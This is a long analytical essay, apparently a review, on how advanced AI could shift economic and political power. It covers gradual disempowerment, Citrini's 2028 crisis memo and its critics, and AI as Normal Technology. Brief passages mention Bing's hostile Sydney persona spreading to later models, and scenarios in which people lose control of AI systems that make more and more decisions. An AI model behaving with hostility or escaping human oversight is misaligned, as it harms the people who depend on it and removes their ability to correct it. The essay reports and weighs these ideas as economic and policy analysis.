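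That time may be short. In April 2025, Drago and Laine thought people had at least a few years, partly because AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks reliably if the trend at the time continued. Their figures came from the evaluator METR, which had found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. They thought breakthroughs would probably shorten the doubling time, and halving it would cut the seven years to about three and a half.

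Drago also has a business interest in the remedies. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse with Luke Drago* lists him as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which takes a privacy-preserving approach to AI.

### A slower scenario, with more room for government

Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, had already published a long three-part scenario, *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*. He and Drago describe it as close to their median expectation. It has no sudden takeoff, because slow progress in robotics delays the transformation of the physical economy. This gives politicians time to react.

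In the scenario, the American government never nationalises the AI companies, and several keep competing. People from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about AI, get important government jobs dealing with the technology. The leaders of the United States and China could neglect citizens whose work no longer matters, but their self-image restrains them. The Americans see themselves as a freedom-loving people, and the Chinese see themselves as guardians of a civilisation.

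One reader objected that companies with their own robots and so much freedom would in effect have replaced the American government. Laine replied that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power, and that one government would face several rival companies. But the scenario's account of the mid and late 2030s doesn't mention the companies, so it doesn't show how the government succeeded. Another reader credited the effective altruists with preventing the worst outcomes, but Laine thought the leaders' self-image mattered far more. He cited the historian Christopher Brown's argument that early British opposition to slavery came more from Britons' pride in their own liberty than from concern for the slaves. A third reader wanted governments to plan together for mass job losses, perhaps through a United Nations body that included large companies.

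Laine's answer about self-image is hard to reconcile with *The Intelligence Curse*, which says that powerful organisations do not look after people out of kindness. In Laine's scenario, something like conscience protects people after the incentives to do so have gone. The two views could both be true if conscience outlasts the incentives for a while, but British slavery is not a reassuring precedent, because organised opposition began in the 1780s and Parliament did not vote to end slavery in most of the empire until 1833.

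### How the economy, culture and the state depend on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, "alignment" means how well any system, whether a government or a computer program, gives people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep large systems aligned deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

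People are both producers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for work has long been around 60 percent. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and that money comes mainly from working for companies. If AI does the work, people earn less, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

Culture, including beliefs, customs and art, has always spread through human minds. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea might survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and later models from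 other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, which helped bring democracy about two generations later. Individual officials also matter, because a soldier can refuse to shoot and a clerk can interpret a rule generously. AI could replace taxpayers, soldiers and clerks.

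Competition pushes all three systems in this direction. Firms that insist on close human oversight become slower than their rivals, as do armies. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Workers and firms may stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes that replacement more likely.

In a mild outcome, people live well but no longer decide where society goes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little influence within modern states. In a severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some necessities become unaffordable. Drago and Laine mostly fear that a few powerful people will neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think those few might also lose control, because AI systems would make more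 and more of their decisions.

### A cup of coffee

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example to explain the economy. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want wages, and customers can pay for it because someone else wants their work. The example can be extended to the state and culture.

Suppose a chain of cafés replaces 10,000 workers, who earned $30,000 each, with machines that cost $100 million a year. It saves $300 million in wages, so its profit rises by $200 million. Rival chains have to follow. If other industries do the same, fewer people can afford coffee, and landlords may get more rent from a company that services delivery robots than from a café.

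The government used to collect $75 million from the workers, at a tax rate of 25 percent. It now collects $40 million from the extra profit, at 20 percent, and pays each former worker a basic income of $15,000, which costs $150 million in total. The government therefore pays a net $110 million to support the former workers, who depend on it to keep paying.

Culture then affects whether it does. The chain can spend some of its extra profit on lobbying against higher taxes and advertising the benefits of automation, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and public opinion. Former baristas no longer meet at work, and if they spend more time with AI companions, they may have fewer friends to campaign with. A weaker campaign makes a cut in the basic income easier to pass, and with a lower income, even fewer people buy coffee.

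A reasonable manager, customer or official might take each of these steps. The example also shows that a basic income can solve the economic problem but moves the risk to the state, because people come to depend entirely on the government just as it stops needing them.

Some retellings of the gradual disempowerment scenario leave out the government. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and then to people who cannot afford to survive. The accompanying text does say that someone would have to make sure people's needs were met, but the main question is whether anyone would do so.

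Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight and developing AI delegates that speak for individuals. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

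### Carvalho's economy that never takes off

Kulveit and colleagues imagine a booming economy that people no longer direct. Carvalho explores a tail risk in which the economy probably would not boom and GDP might even shrink. He describes three processes that could make the effects of AI much worse than those of earlier automation.

The first begins with governments that badly need growth and fear foreign rivals. They give AI companies separate, looser laws, and the companies use this advantage to buy up energy, logistics and other industries. Security agencies become partners of the companies. A company could then punish a country by cutting off its AI services, like a national strike by owners instead of workers.

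The second is the breakdown of democratic institutions once the rich no longer need other people. Some of the rich might withdraw into private estates staffed by machines. GDP mostly counts things that people sell, so it would leave out much of what an estate's robots did for its owner, such as growing food and guarding the gates.

The third process is a fall in human ability. If people expect AI to outcompete them, they may learn less and have fewer skilled people to learn from. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and produces 10 units, so each unit costs $4. A machine that makes a unit for $5 is too expensive to replace the worker. If the next generation of workers produces only 7 units an hour for the same pay, each unit costs about $5.70, and the machine is now cheaper although it has not improved. The economy becomes more automated and less productive. Workers could keep their jobs by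 accepting less than $35 an hour, but lower pay would give them even less reason to train.

There is little evidence yet that this would happen across a whole economy, and one of Carvalho's own examples suggests the opposite. After DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, Lee retired, but other players studied the machines' moves and improved. In 2023 a human beat a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness. But Carvalho thinks the closest historical precedent for his scenario is what colonialism did to Indigenous societies.

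Carvalho would have competition regulators try to limit economic control instead of looking mainly at the effect on consumers. An AI company could sell excellent, cheap services to everyone and still become powerful enough to threaten governments. He also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, which would make them harder to capture in advance, and having advanced countries outside the United States build their own AI systems.

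### From "not needed" to "not served"

All three works rely on the idea that powerful people stop serving those they no longer need. Drago and Laine's two reasons for serving people, together with the conscience in Laine's scenario, can be written as a rough condition. A government has reason to serve someone if

b + t + m ≥ c

where b is the money the person brings in, t is what leaders would pay to avoid the threat that the person's anger poses to their power, m is what they would pay out of conviction, and c is the cost of serving the person.

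A worker who pays $15,000 a year in tax and uses $12,000 of public services meets the condition through b alone. A pensioner who pays $4,000 and costs $30,000 does not, so t and m have to supply the other $26,000. In rich democracies they do, because pensioners vote and taxpayers expect to grow old. Since 2011 Britain has raised its state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 percent, with one exception in 2022.

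Full automation would put almost everyone in the pensioner's position. This alone would not end public services, because people could still vote. But the British pension formula guarantees an increase of only 2.5 percent a year, so their payments could lag far behind the economy, as a slowly rising basic income would.

Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment either. South Africa's mines depended on black workers throughout the colour bar, and plantation owners depended completely on slaves. The power to withhold something or cause trouble is what has protected people. Carvalho attributes the European welfare state partly to fear of socialist revolution, which is close to Eibl and Hertog's explanation for Oman.

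Votes and constitutional rights also depend on people who enforce them. Amending the American constitution requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. A president who ignored that rule today would need the help of many officers, police and officials, most of whom have families who would suffer from the change. Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing here, because AI could make those people's consent unnecessary. Automating armies, police forces and government offices therefore endangers political rights more than automating accounting does. If robots arrive later than office software, as Drago and Laine expect, many people will lose their jobs while soldiers and police are still human. Citizens could use that period to win stronger guarantees.

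Growth would make universal payments more affordable. Paying each of about 340 million Americans $50,000 a year would cost $17 trillion, which is more than half of current US output but only about 6 percent of an economy ten times as large. Even leaders with a weak conscience might pay that. If Carvalho is right and growth does not accelerate sharply, the payments would remain very expensive.

Drago and Laine reply that competition between states could prevent generosity no matter how much wealth there is. They cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on how military technology determines which societies survive. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. AI would resemble bronze if only a few companies could afford the best systems, and iron if good models were cheap enough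 for most people to run.

Generosity may be only a fairly small disadvantage in such a competition. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow by 20 percent a year, but one spends 5 percent of its output on its people, which lowers its growth to 19 percent. After 20 years, the other country's economy is about 18 percent larger. That matters in an arms race, but many countries have survived next to much larger neighbours. Generosity would be a greater disadvantage if a small lead in AI gave one side a decisive military advantage.

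### Resistance before the machines arrive

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society in which each change makes the next one worse, leading to disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects far more conflict, because people react to what they believe is coming as well as to what has already happened. Customers who believe that a sound bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new laws or political upheaval before AI can cause that unemployment. He calls such a break a social singularity.

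The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, regulation and revolution, and give reasons why each might fail. But their reasons mostly apply after companies have become richer and governments have automated their police. They say much less about the years before that, when opponents could still quit their jobs or withhold taxes.

Expectations can also speed up automation. If students give up accountancy because they expect AI to do it soon, employers have fewer accountants to hire and more reason to buy the software. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would usually outweigh this effect, and he uses historical comparisons to suggest possibilities, not to measure how likely they are.

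Workers have acted early in at least one recent case. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, with automation among their main concerns. The six-year contract they later won keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports. They could demand this because the ports could not yet run without them.

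## Citrini's 2028 crisis: falling demand and failing credit

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* describes a financial crisis that starts when workers replaced by AI lose their wages and spend less. Citrini, an investment research firm, published it on February 22, 2026 as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. Most people know it as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". In the memo, AI works as well as its developers hoped, yet American unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak of nearly 8,000.

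### From software discounts to mortgages

In Citrini's scenario, the trouble starts in software. By 2026 a competent programmer with AI tools can copy the main functions of a mid-sized business program in weeks, and a purchasing manager who mentions this to a supplier gets a 30 percent discount. ServiceNow, which charges for each employee who uses its software, suffers because its customers bargain harder and because those that dismiss 15 percent of their staff also cancel 15 percent of their licences. In October 2026 the company dismisses 15 percent of its own workforce and spends the savings on AI.

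Early in 2027, people start letting AI agents shop for them. The agents compare every price and don't renew subscriptions by default, so companies that rely on customers' inertia lose their margins. Commissions for home buyers' agents fall from 2.5–3 percent to under 1 percent. New delivery apps pass 90 to 95 percent of the fee to the driver, which ruins DoorDash. Some agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, to avoid card fees of 2 to 3 percent.

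In the memo, white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending. A product manager at Salesforce who earned $180,000 loses her job and ends up earning $45,000 driving for Uber, and thousands of people like her push down other drivers' pay. Those who still have office jobs save more in case they are next. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

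In the scenario, loans to software companies then go bad. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, has grown to over $2.5 trillion, and much of it went to these companies on the assumption that their customers would keep renewing. In September 2027 Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and its lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar. Some of the largest lenders own life insurers and have invested households' retirement savings in such loans. Regulators demand that the insurers hold more capital when nobody wants to supply it, and markets crash in November.

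In Citrini's scenario, house prices by June 2028 are down 11 percent in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin, and borrowers with excellent credit have begun to miss payments. Citrini expects this to become a full mortgage crisis later that year if nothing changes, because America's $13 trillion of mortgages depend on people keeping roughly the incomes they had when they borrowed.

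### The authors' interests and the fall in share prices

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that James van Geelen founded Citrini in 2023. Citrini sells investment ideas, and it promises subscribers in its slogan that they will never have to ask "what's the trade?" Eleven days before the memo, Citrini (2026) told them that money was leaving software for physical goods, and recommended makers of specialised materials. A fall in software shares would make that advice look good.

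The idea for the memo came from Alap Shah, managing partner of the investment firm Lotus Technology Management and chief executive of the company Littlebird (Stocktwits, *Michael Burry Cites This Interesting Thought Experiment From Citrini Research On AI*, 2026). Shah soon went on television to call for a tax on windfall gains from AI (Bloomberg, *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI*, 2026). Citrini calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and says that parts of it certainly won't happen.

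Investors still took the memo seriously. It came out on a Sunday, and on Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.04 percent and the Dow Jones 1.66 percent, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*. But other news may have contributed, as President Trump had just threatened to raise global tariffs to 15 percent and tension with Iran was growing. IBM lost 13 percent that day after news that Anthropic's Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many IBM customers still use. KKR, one of the private lenders in the memo, lost 8.9 percent. *Stock Market Update* links the weakness in such firms partly to restrictions on withdrawals that Blue Owl, another lender, had imposed the week before.

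The 7.2 percent fall in American Express shares is the best evidence that the memo itself moved prices. Citrini had named American Express as the card company that AI would hurt most, and the day's other news had little to do with cards. But a 1 percent fall in the whole market is ordinary for a bad day, and stock futures steadied on Tuesday. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

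Replies came within days. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, accused Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics. Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* started from the same premise but described an economic boom.

### A scenario about creditors

In AI 2027, investors provide money and ask few questions, and there are no creditors. Citrini's plot, by contrast, depends on loan terms, insurance rules and household budgets. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Citrini's scenario an interesting outsider's perspective, because Citrini had not usually taken part in the forum's discussions of AI.

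The memo covers the AI systems in much less detail. By mid-2028 the best of them are substantially smarter than almost all people at almost everything, and they carry out research projects that take weeks. Nobody in the memo questions whether the systems will keep following instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written at length about AI risk, objected that people in such a world would probably lose control and die, which would make falling house prices a minor concern. He also doubted there would be enough computing power to run so many agents so soon.

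The scenario's account of the government is similarly thin. In June 2028 the government has two plans. One would pay displaced workers, using borrowed money and a tax on AI computing. The other would give the public a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure. Lobbyists attack the second plan, the parties quarrel, and neither plan becomes law. Protesters blockade the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

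This is believable for a few months, but harder to believe for more than a year of recession, in an election year, when the people losing their jobs are well-paid professionals who vote and know how to lobby. Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks of the pandemic's start in 2020. In the memo, labour's share of GDP falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent, so replacing all the lost income would cost about 10 percent of GDP a year. Citrini points out that the government accepted deficits of 15 percent during the pandemic. If Congress sent out cheques on that scale in mid-2027, most of what the memo describes in 2028 would not happen.

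Citrini answers that voters understood the pandemic to be temporary, while these workers may never get their old incomes back. That is a stronger reason to expect a long fight over who pays than to expect no emergency money at all.

### Following $100 of wages

The memo's crisis depends on total demand falling when income moves from workers to owners. Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million its employees lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the company keeps $15 million as profit.

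The next step needs some made-up but reasonable numbers. Suppose that out of $100 in wages a worker pays $25 in tax, saves $5, spends $10 on imports and spends $60 on American goods and services. After the job has gone:

- The AI suppliers spend $20 of their $50 on imported chips and $20 on American electricity, building work and staff. The last $10 is profit.
- Profits, including the employer's $50, come to $60. The companies pay $10 in tax and $20 in dividends and keep $30.
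- Shareholders spend $5 of their dividends on American goods and save $15.

American businesses now receive $25 instead of the worker's $60, while companies and shareholders have $45 in new savings. The result depends on what happens to those savings and whether the government helps the worker.

| What happens next | Spending on American output |
|---|---|
| The worker keeps the job | $60 |
| Nobody borrows or invests the $45 | $25 |
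| Nobody invests it, but the worker receives $30 in benefits and spends $25 of it at home | $50 |
| Companies invest $35 of it in America | $60 |
| Companies invest all $45 in America | $70 |

In general, demand falls if

s + i + g < w

where w is what the worker would have spent on domestic output, s is what the new recipients of the money spend on it, i is the extra domestic investment, and g is the extra spending that government transfers make possible. With w at 60 and s at 25, investment and transfers have to supply the other 35. If they don't, the effect spreads, because shopkeepers who lose customers also cut their spending.

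Citrini's own account includes a good deal of investment. Companies in the memo put record profits straight back into AI computing, and the largest cloud companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres. That money pays electricians and power companies as well as chip makers. Imports are the largest leakage from domestic demand, and Citrini mentions that Taiwan and South Korea prosper. Buying Taiwanese chips moves demand to Taiwan without reducing it for the world as a whole.

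Another difficulty is what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. GDP measures what buyers pay for, plus changes in stocks of unsold goods. If nobody bought the output of a data centre, it would soon stop counting towards GDP. Citrini can fairly say that GDP might hold up for a time because investment and rich people's spending replace ordinary people's spending, which would hurt supermarkets but would not be a recession.

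The memo also leaves out much of what customers gain. When the commission on a $500,000 house falls from 2.5 to 1 percent, an estate agent loses $7,500 and someone else has $7,500 more to spend. Mowshowitz criticizes the whole section on shopping agents for this omission. He adds that a company would not keep paying AI suppliers $50 or $70 to do $100 worth of human work, since competition would soon push the price to $7 and then to 70 cents. If he is right, most of the saving goes to customers through lower prices, and the owners of AI have far less income to hoard than Citrini supposes.

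One of Citrini's figures is also hard to reproduce. Citrini estimates that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. If white-collar workers do 75 percent of that spending, and the 2 percent who lose their jobs stop it completely, the direct effect is only 1.5 percent. The rest has to come from unusually big spenders losing their jobs first, or from people who are still employed cutting back out of fear. Fear can cause a drop that large, but it can also pass quickly if the government credibly promises help.

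### Why economists doubt a lasting collapse

In a June 2026 interview with Patel, *What remains scarce after AGI*, the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell argued that a collapse in demand is unlikely. Imas directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, which would prefer them to be right, but he has also set out how a collapse could happen.

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes the unusual combination of conditions needed for advanced AI to shrink the economy. Most people must lack the money to buy what the machines make, and the people who do have money must already have all they want. Firms then cut production and investment, and output falls although the technology could produce more than ever. Economists call a milder version of this "indebted demand", in which money moves from borrowers, who spend most of what they get, to savers, who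 don't.

The doubtful part of the argument is that the rich run out of things to buy. There is a limit to what a billionaire can personally consume, but he can always pay for another data centre, a rocket or more robots. The rich families in *Capital in the 22nd Century* save most of their income for a century and never cause a shortage of demand, because their savings buy machines. Patel also asked Imas and Trammell about people or AI systems that value wealth for its own sake. They would still have to hold their wealth in some form, and if they hold it in new factories, somebody gets paid to build them. Demand is at risk when they prefer to hold cash or government bonds, or bid up the price of existing land.

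Imas mentions a model by Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, that reaches the same result by a different route. In the model, young people save out of their wages. When automation lowers those wages, they save less, the economy accumulates less capital, and later generations end up poorer. The cause is too little saving, while in Citrini's crisis it is too much, so a policy that fixed one problem could make the other worse.

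In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen goes further than Imas and sees no demand problem. If prices fall, money and other savings buy more, so the people who hold them can spend more. Economists call this the Pigou effect. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, can also create money, and if there are many profitable AI projects, people will want to borrow and invest it. Creating money doesn't raise spending in a liquidity trap, when interest rates are near zero and people hold on to any extra money. But Cowen thinks a liquidity trap would require miserable prospects for both investment and consumption, which would be unusual in an AI boom.

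The memo's own numbers support Cowen's argument. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3 to 3.2 percent as the bond market begins to expect weaker consumption. A rate of 3.2 percent suggests the Fed still has plenty of room to cut rates.

Mowshowitz doubts that monetary policy would be enough but thinks that government payments would be. During the pandemic, governments handed out money while the economy was producing less, which helped to cause inflation. In Citrini's scenario, production per hour rises rapidly, so there is more to buy with the money, and later growth would make the debt easier to carry. Mowshowitz argues that the problem can be solved as long as the government can still tax and print money, and that a country whose government can't has worse problems than weak demand. He gives that last possibility too little attention, because a government that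 can no longer tax AI companies might keep holding elections and paying pensions, badly, for years before anyone agreed that it had lost power.

He is also sceptical about the mortgages. Citrini's borrowers put down 20 percent, so the buyer of a $1 million house borrows $800,000. After an 11 percent fall in prices the house is worth $890,000, and an owner who can't pay can sell it, repay the bank and have some money left. The bank starts to lose money only when prices fall by roughly 20 percent or when owners can't find buyers. But American house prices fell by about a quarter after 2006, and in Citrini's San Francisco the likely buyers are losing their jobs too.

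### The months before anything adjusts

All of these replies describe where the economy ends up, but much of Citrini's case is about the transition. Layoffs reduce income immediately, while lower prices, new businesses and acts of Congress take months or years.

The American safety net also suits these workers badly. California has long capped unemployment benefit at $450 a week, normally for 26 weeks. That is about 13 percent of the product manager's old salary of $180,000. If her mortgage costs $4,000 a month, she owes $48,000 a year, more than she earns from Uber. Falling prices don't reduce that payment, because it is fixed in dollars. Cowen's Pigou effect makes people with savings richer, but falling prices also increase the real burden of debt, and the people who owe the most may cut their spending by more than savers raise theirs.

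The 2008 crisis shows how long weak demand can last. The United States could produce as much as before, and the Fed cut its interest rate nearly to zero that December. Unemployment still reached 10 percent in October 2009 and took about six years to get back to 5 percent. Anyone who says a central bank can always restore demand has to explain this slow recovery.

A central bank might also restore demand without restoring the jobs. Cheap credit encourages a company to expand, but the company will not hire an accountant for work that software does at a hundredth of the cost. Fed governor Lisa Cook has warned that the Fed might not be able to counter job losses from AI, as Mish discusses in *Fed’s Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*. Cowen could therefore be right that spending holds up, and white-collar unemployment could still be very high. This happens in Korinek and colleagues'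 extreme scenario, whose model excludes feedback from lost demand. Unemployment is slightly higher than in Citrini's scenario and the labour share is nearly the same, but GDP is a third higher than it would be without AI.

History offers some support for both sides. Imas reminded Patel that around 1820 the economist David Ricardo came to fear that machines would put everyone out of work. Most of the jobs Ricardo knew did disappear, but goods became cheap and people spent the difference on services. This adjustment was slow, however. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. Owners invested much of their profit, so demand did not collapse in those sixty years, although handloom weavers still lost their livelihoods.

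A lasting collapse of the kind Citrini fears therefore seems unlikely, but two or three bad years seem quite possible. How bad would depend mostly on how soon Congress acted and how much debt households and companies had when the downturn started.

### AI borrowing in 2026

Companies were borrowing heavily for AI by late 2026. In November the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system.

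Circular financing can add to the danger. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and its share price rises, even though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. Everyone does well if customers turn up later, but if they don't, the chip maker loses both its investment and one of its largest buyers, and lenders who took its sales as a sign of health lose money too.

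Citrini was right that AI could cause trouble through credit markets, and it was sensible to look at life insurers. The bank MUFG did not see enough evidence that private credit alone endangered the banking system, but thought it might become an issue for insurers. The memo may be too optimistic in assuming that private lenders have their investors' money locked up for seven to ten years. Blue Owl's restrictions on withdrawals in February showed that some investors in such funds could already ask for their money back.

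But heavy borrowing to build data centres is mainly a danger if AI disappoints, because the profits meant to repay the loans don't arrive. Citrini's crisis happens because AI succeeds. Nvidia reports record revenues throughout, and the firms that default are those AI has replaced. A lender that owned both data-centre bonds and software loans would be partly protected, since a bad outcome for one should be good for the other.

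In an intermediate case, AI might be good enough to ruin software companies but so cheap that nobody makes much money selling it. American businesses' use of free Chinese models is a step in that direction. Both kinds of loan could then fail together, which does not happen in Citrini's memo.

If the largest cloud companies issued $300 billion of bonds in a year, that would equal about 2 percent of the American mortgage market, and they could repay the debt from their other profitable businesses. In the memo, private credit funds told investors that software made up 7 to 13 percent of their assets. If the share were 10 percent and half of that were lost, the funds would lose about $125 billion. A 1 percent loss on mortgages would be as large, so Citrini's scenario becomes a second 2008 only if mortgages fail too.

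Heavy borrowing is not evidence about how many jobs AI will replace. A crash in AI shares and bonds could raise unemployment by putting builders and suppliers out of work, even if AI replaced no one. After the internet bubble burst in 2000, American unemployment rose from about 4 percent to a little over 6. AI could also replace white-collar workers while every cloud company paid its debts on time.

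Evidence about jobs is poor. Imas told Patel that economists lack good data on which jobs appear and disappear, and on how much more people buy when prices fall. He also noted that the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs was higher than at any time except 2000. That doesn't fit well with the wave of layoffs that Citrini dated to early 2026. But it doesn't rule out the scenario, because in the memo the headline unemployment rate stays steady through 2026, and new claims for unemployment benefits jump to 487,000 only in the third quarter of 2027.

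## AI as Normal Technology: institutions as the limit on speed

In Citrini's scenario, companies start replacing office workers almost as soon as AI can do the work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect changes on that scale to take decades. They gave their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 came out. They describe this forecast as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

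Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, not to suggest that its effects will be minor, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing. They claim that AI changes society only when people and organisations put it to use, which is slow however fast the technology improves. A laboratory breakthrough is therefore not evidence against their claim, as they point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), and a disappointing new model is not evidence for it. Testing their forecast requires evidence from workplaces and the national accounts.

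### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new habits, new kinds of firms and new laws. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. People who build simple apps with it are early adopters, and diffusion might lead to everyone tailoring software to their own needs.

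The later stages can take decades, as they did with electricity. Productivity statistics showed little effect for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, and then they had to hire, train and manage people differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. This use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies a gain of about 25 percent in each hour that people used AI. With the same gain per hour, people would have to use AI for 20 percent of working hours to raise productivity by 5 percent. A better model can increase the gain per hour, but the number of hours depends on how people organise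 their work.

### Why hospitals are slow

Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on the doctor's own diagnosis. In real use, that information comes too late to help. Better methods will catch more such mistakes, but hospitals can find out whether a tool works only by trying it on patients, and they must still wait just as long to see whether those patients recover or get worse.

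Regulators have not stopped new products. City Journal reports that the number of AI applications approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rose from about 40 to more than 1,200 in ten years, or about 40 percent a year. Most help doctors read scans.

Approval doesn't show how much doctors use a product. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Those figures are too old to show what doctors do with the much better models of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice suits and professional codes to keep doctors from handing over their decisions even with better models. AHRQ, an American health agency, recommends that hospitals train staff, set up ways to report AI errors and check performance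 against the supplier's claims.

How a hospital is paid also affects whether it gains from AI. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu, who have built sepsis tools themselves, explain that AI can lose money for a hospital that charges for each procedure, because better care may mean fewer procedures. Suppose a procedure costs the hospital $8,000 and brings in $10,000, and an AI system makes 100 procedures a year unnecessary. The hospital loses $200,000 in profit, before paying for the software. If it received a fixed annual sum per patient instead, it would save $800,000. Slow adoption that looks like institutional caution can therefore be an ordinary business decision.

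### Who gains while adoption is slow

The four stages explain how fast AI spreads, but not who owns it or who profits. Adoption could take thirty years in an economy of small firms or in one with five giant owners. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect AI to cause harms like those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, including inequality, and they oppose concentrated power.

There is some evidence that delay helps firms that are already ahead. El Español's *El gigante y el solitario* (2026) describes a study of 2,596 American companies by Suraj Srinivasan, Wilbur Chen and Bullipe Chintha. Two years after ChatGPT's release, leading firms whose staff did a lot of work that generative AI could affect had outperformed their competitors on the stock market by 39 percentage points. Firms that had not already built up data skills and know-how did not have this advantage. ServiceNow, one of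 the companies AI damages in Citrini's memo, is well prepared, with one data specialist for every eleven employees, compared with one for every forty at a typical company.

Share prices reflect what investors expect from AI, and those expectations may be wrong. If they are right, the slowness of other organisations is worth a lot to shareholders in the leading firms, and so mainly to the richest households.

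Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that more and more people's jobs will be to specify what AI should do and check that it does so, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts almost the opposite from the same market forces, because close human oversight slows firms down. The disagreement is partly about the kind of oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms that have a person approve every decision will lose to competitors, and they put their hopes in audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

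The rest of the argument depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is driverless cars, where the cautious company Waymo leads and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and shut down. A car crash has a visible victim and an obvious culprit, but a job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects may never find out, and the employer loses little. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms in many industries cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the consequences, and they call the remedies well understood. Getting governments to adopt those remedies can still be hard, so a forecast that relies on regulation needs some account of who will demand it. New York overhauled its factory laws after 146 workers died in the Triangle shirtwaist fire of 1911, but unions and reformers had to campaign for the changes.

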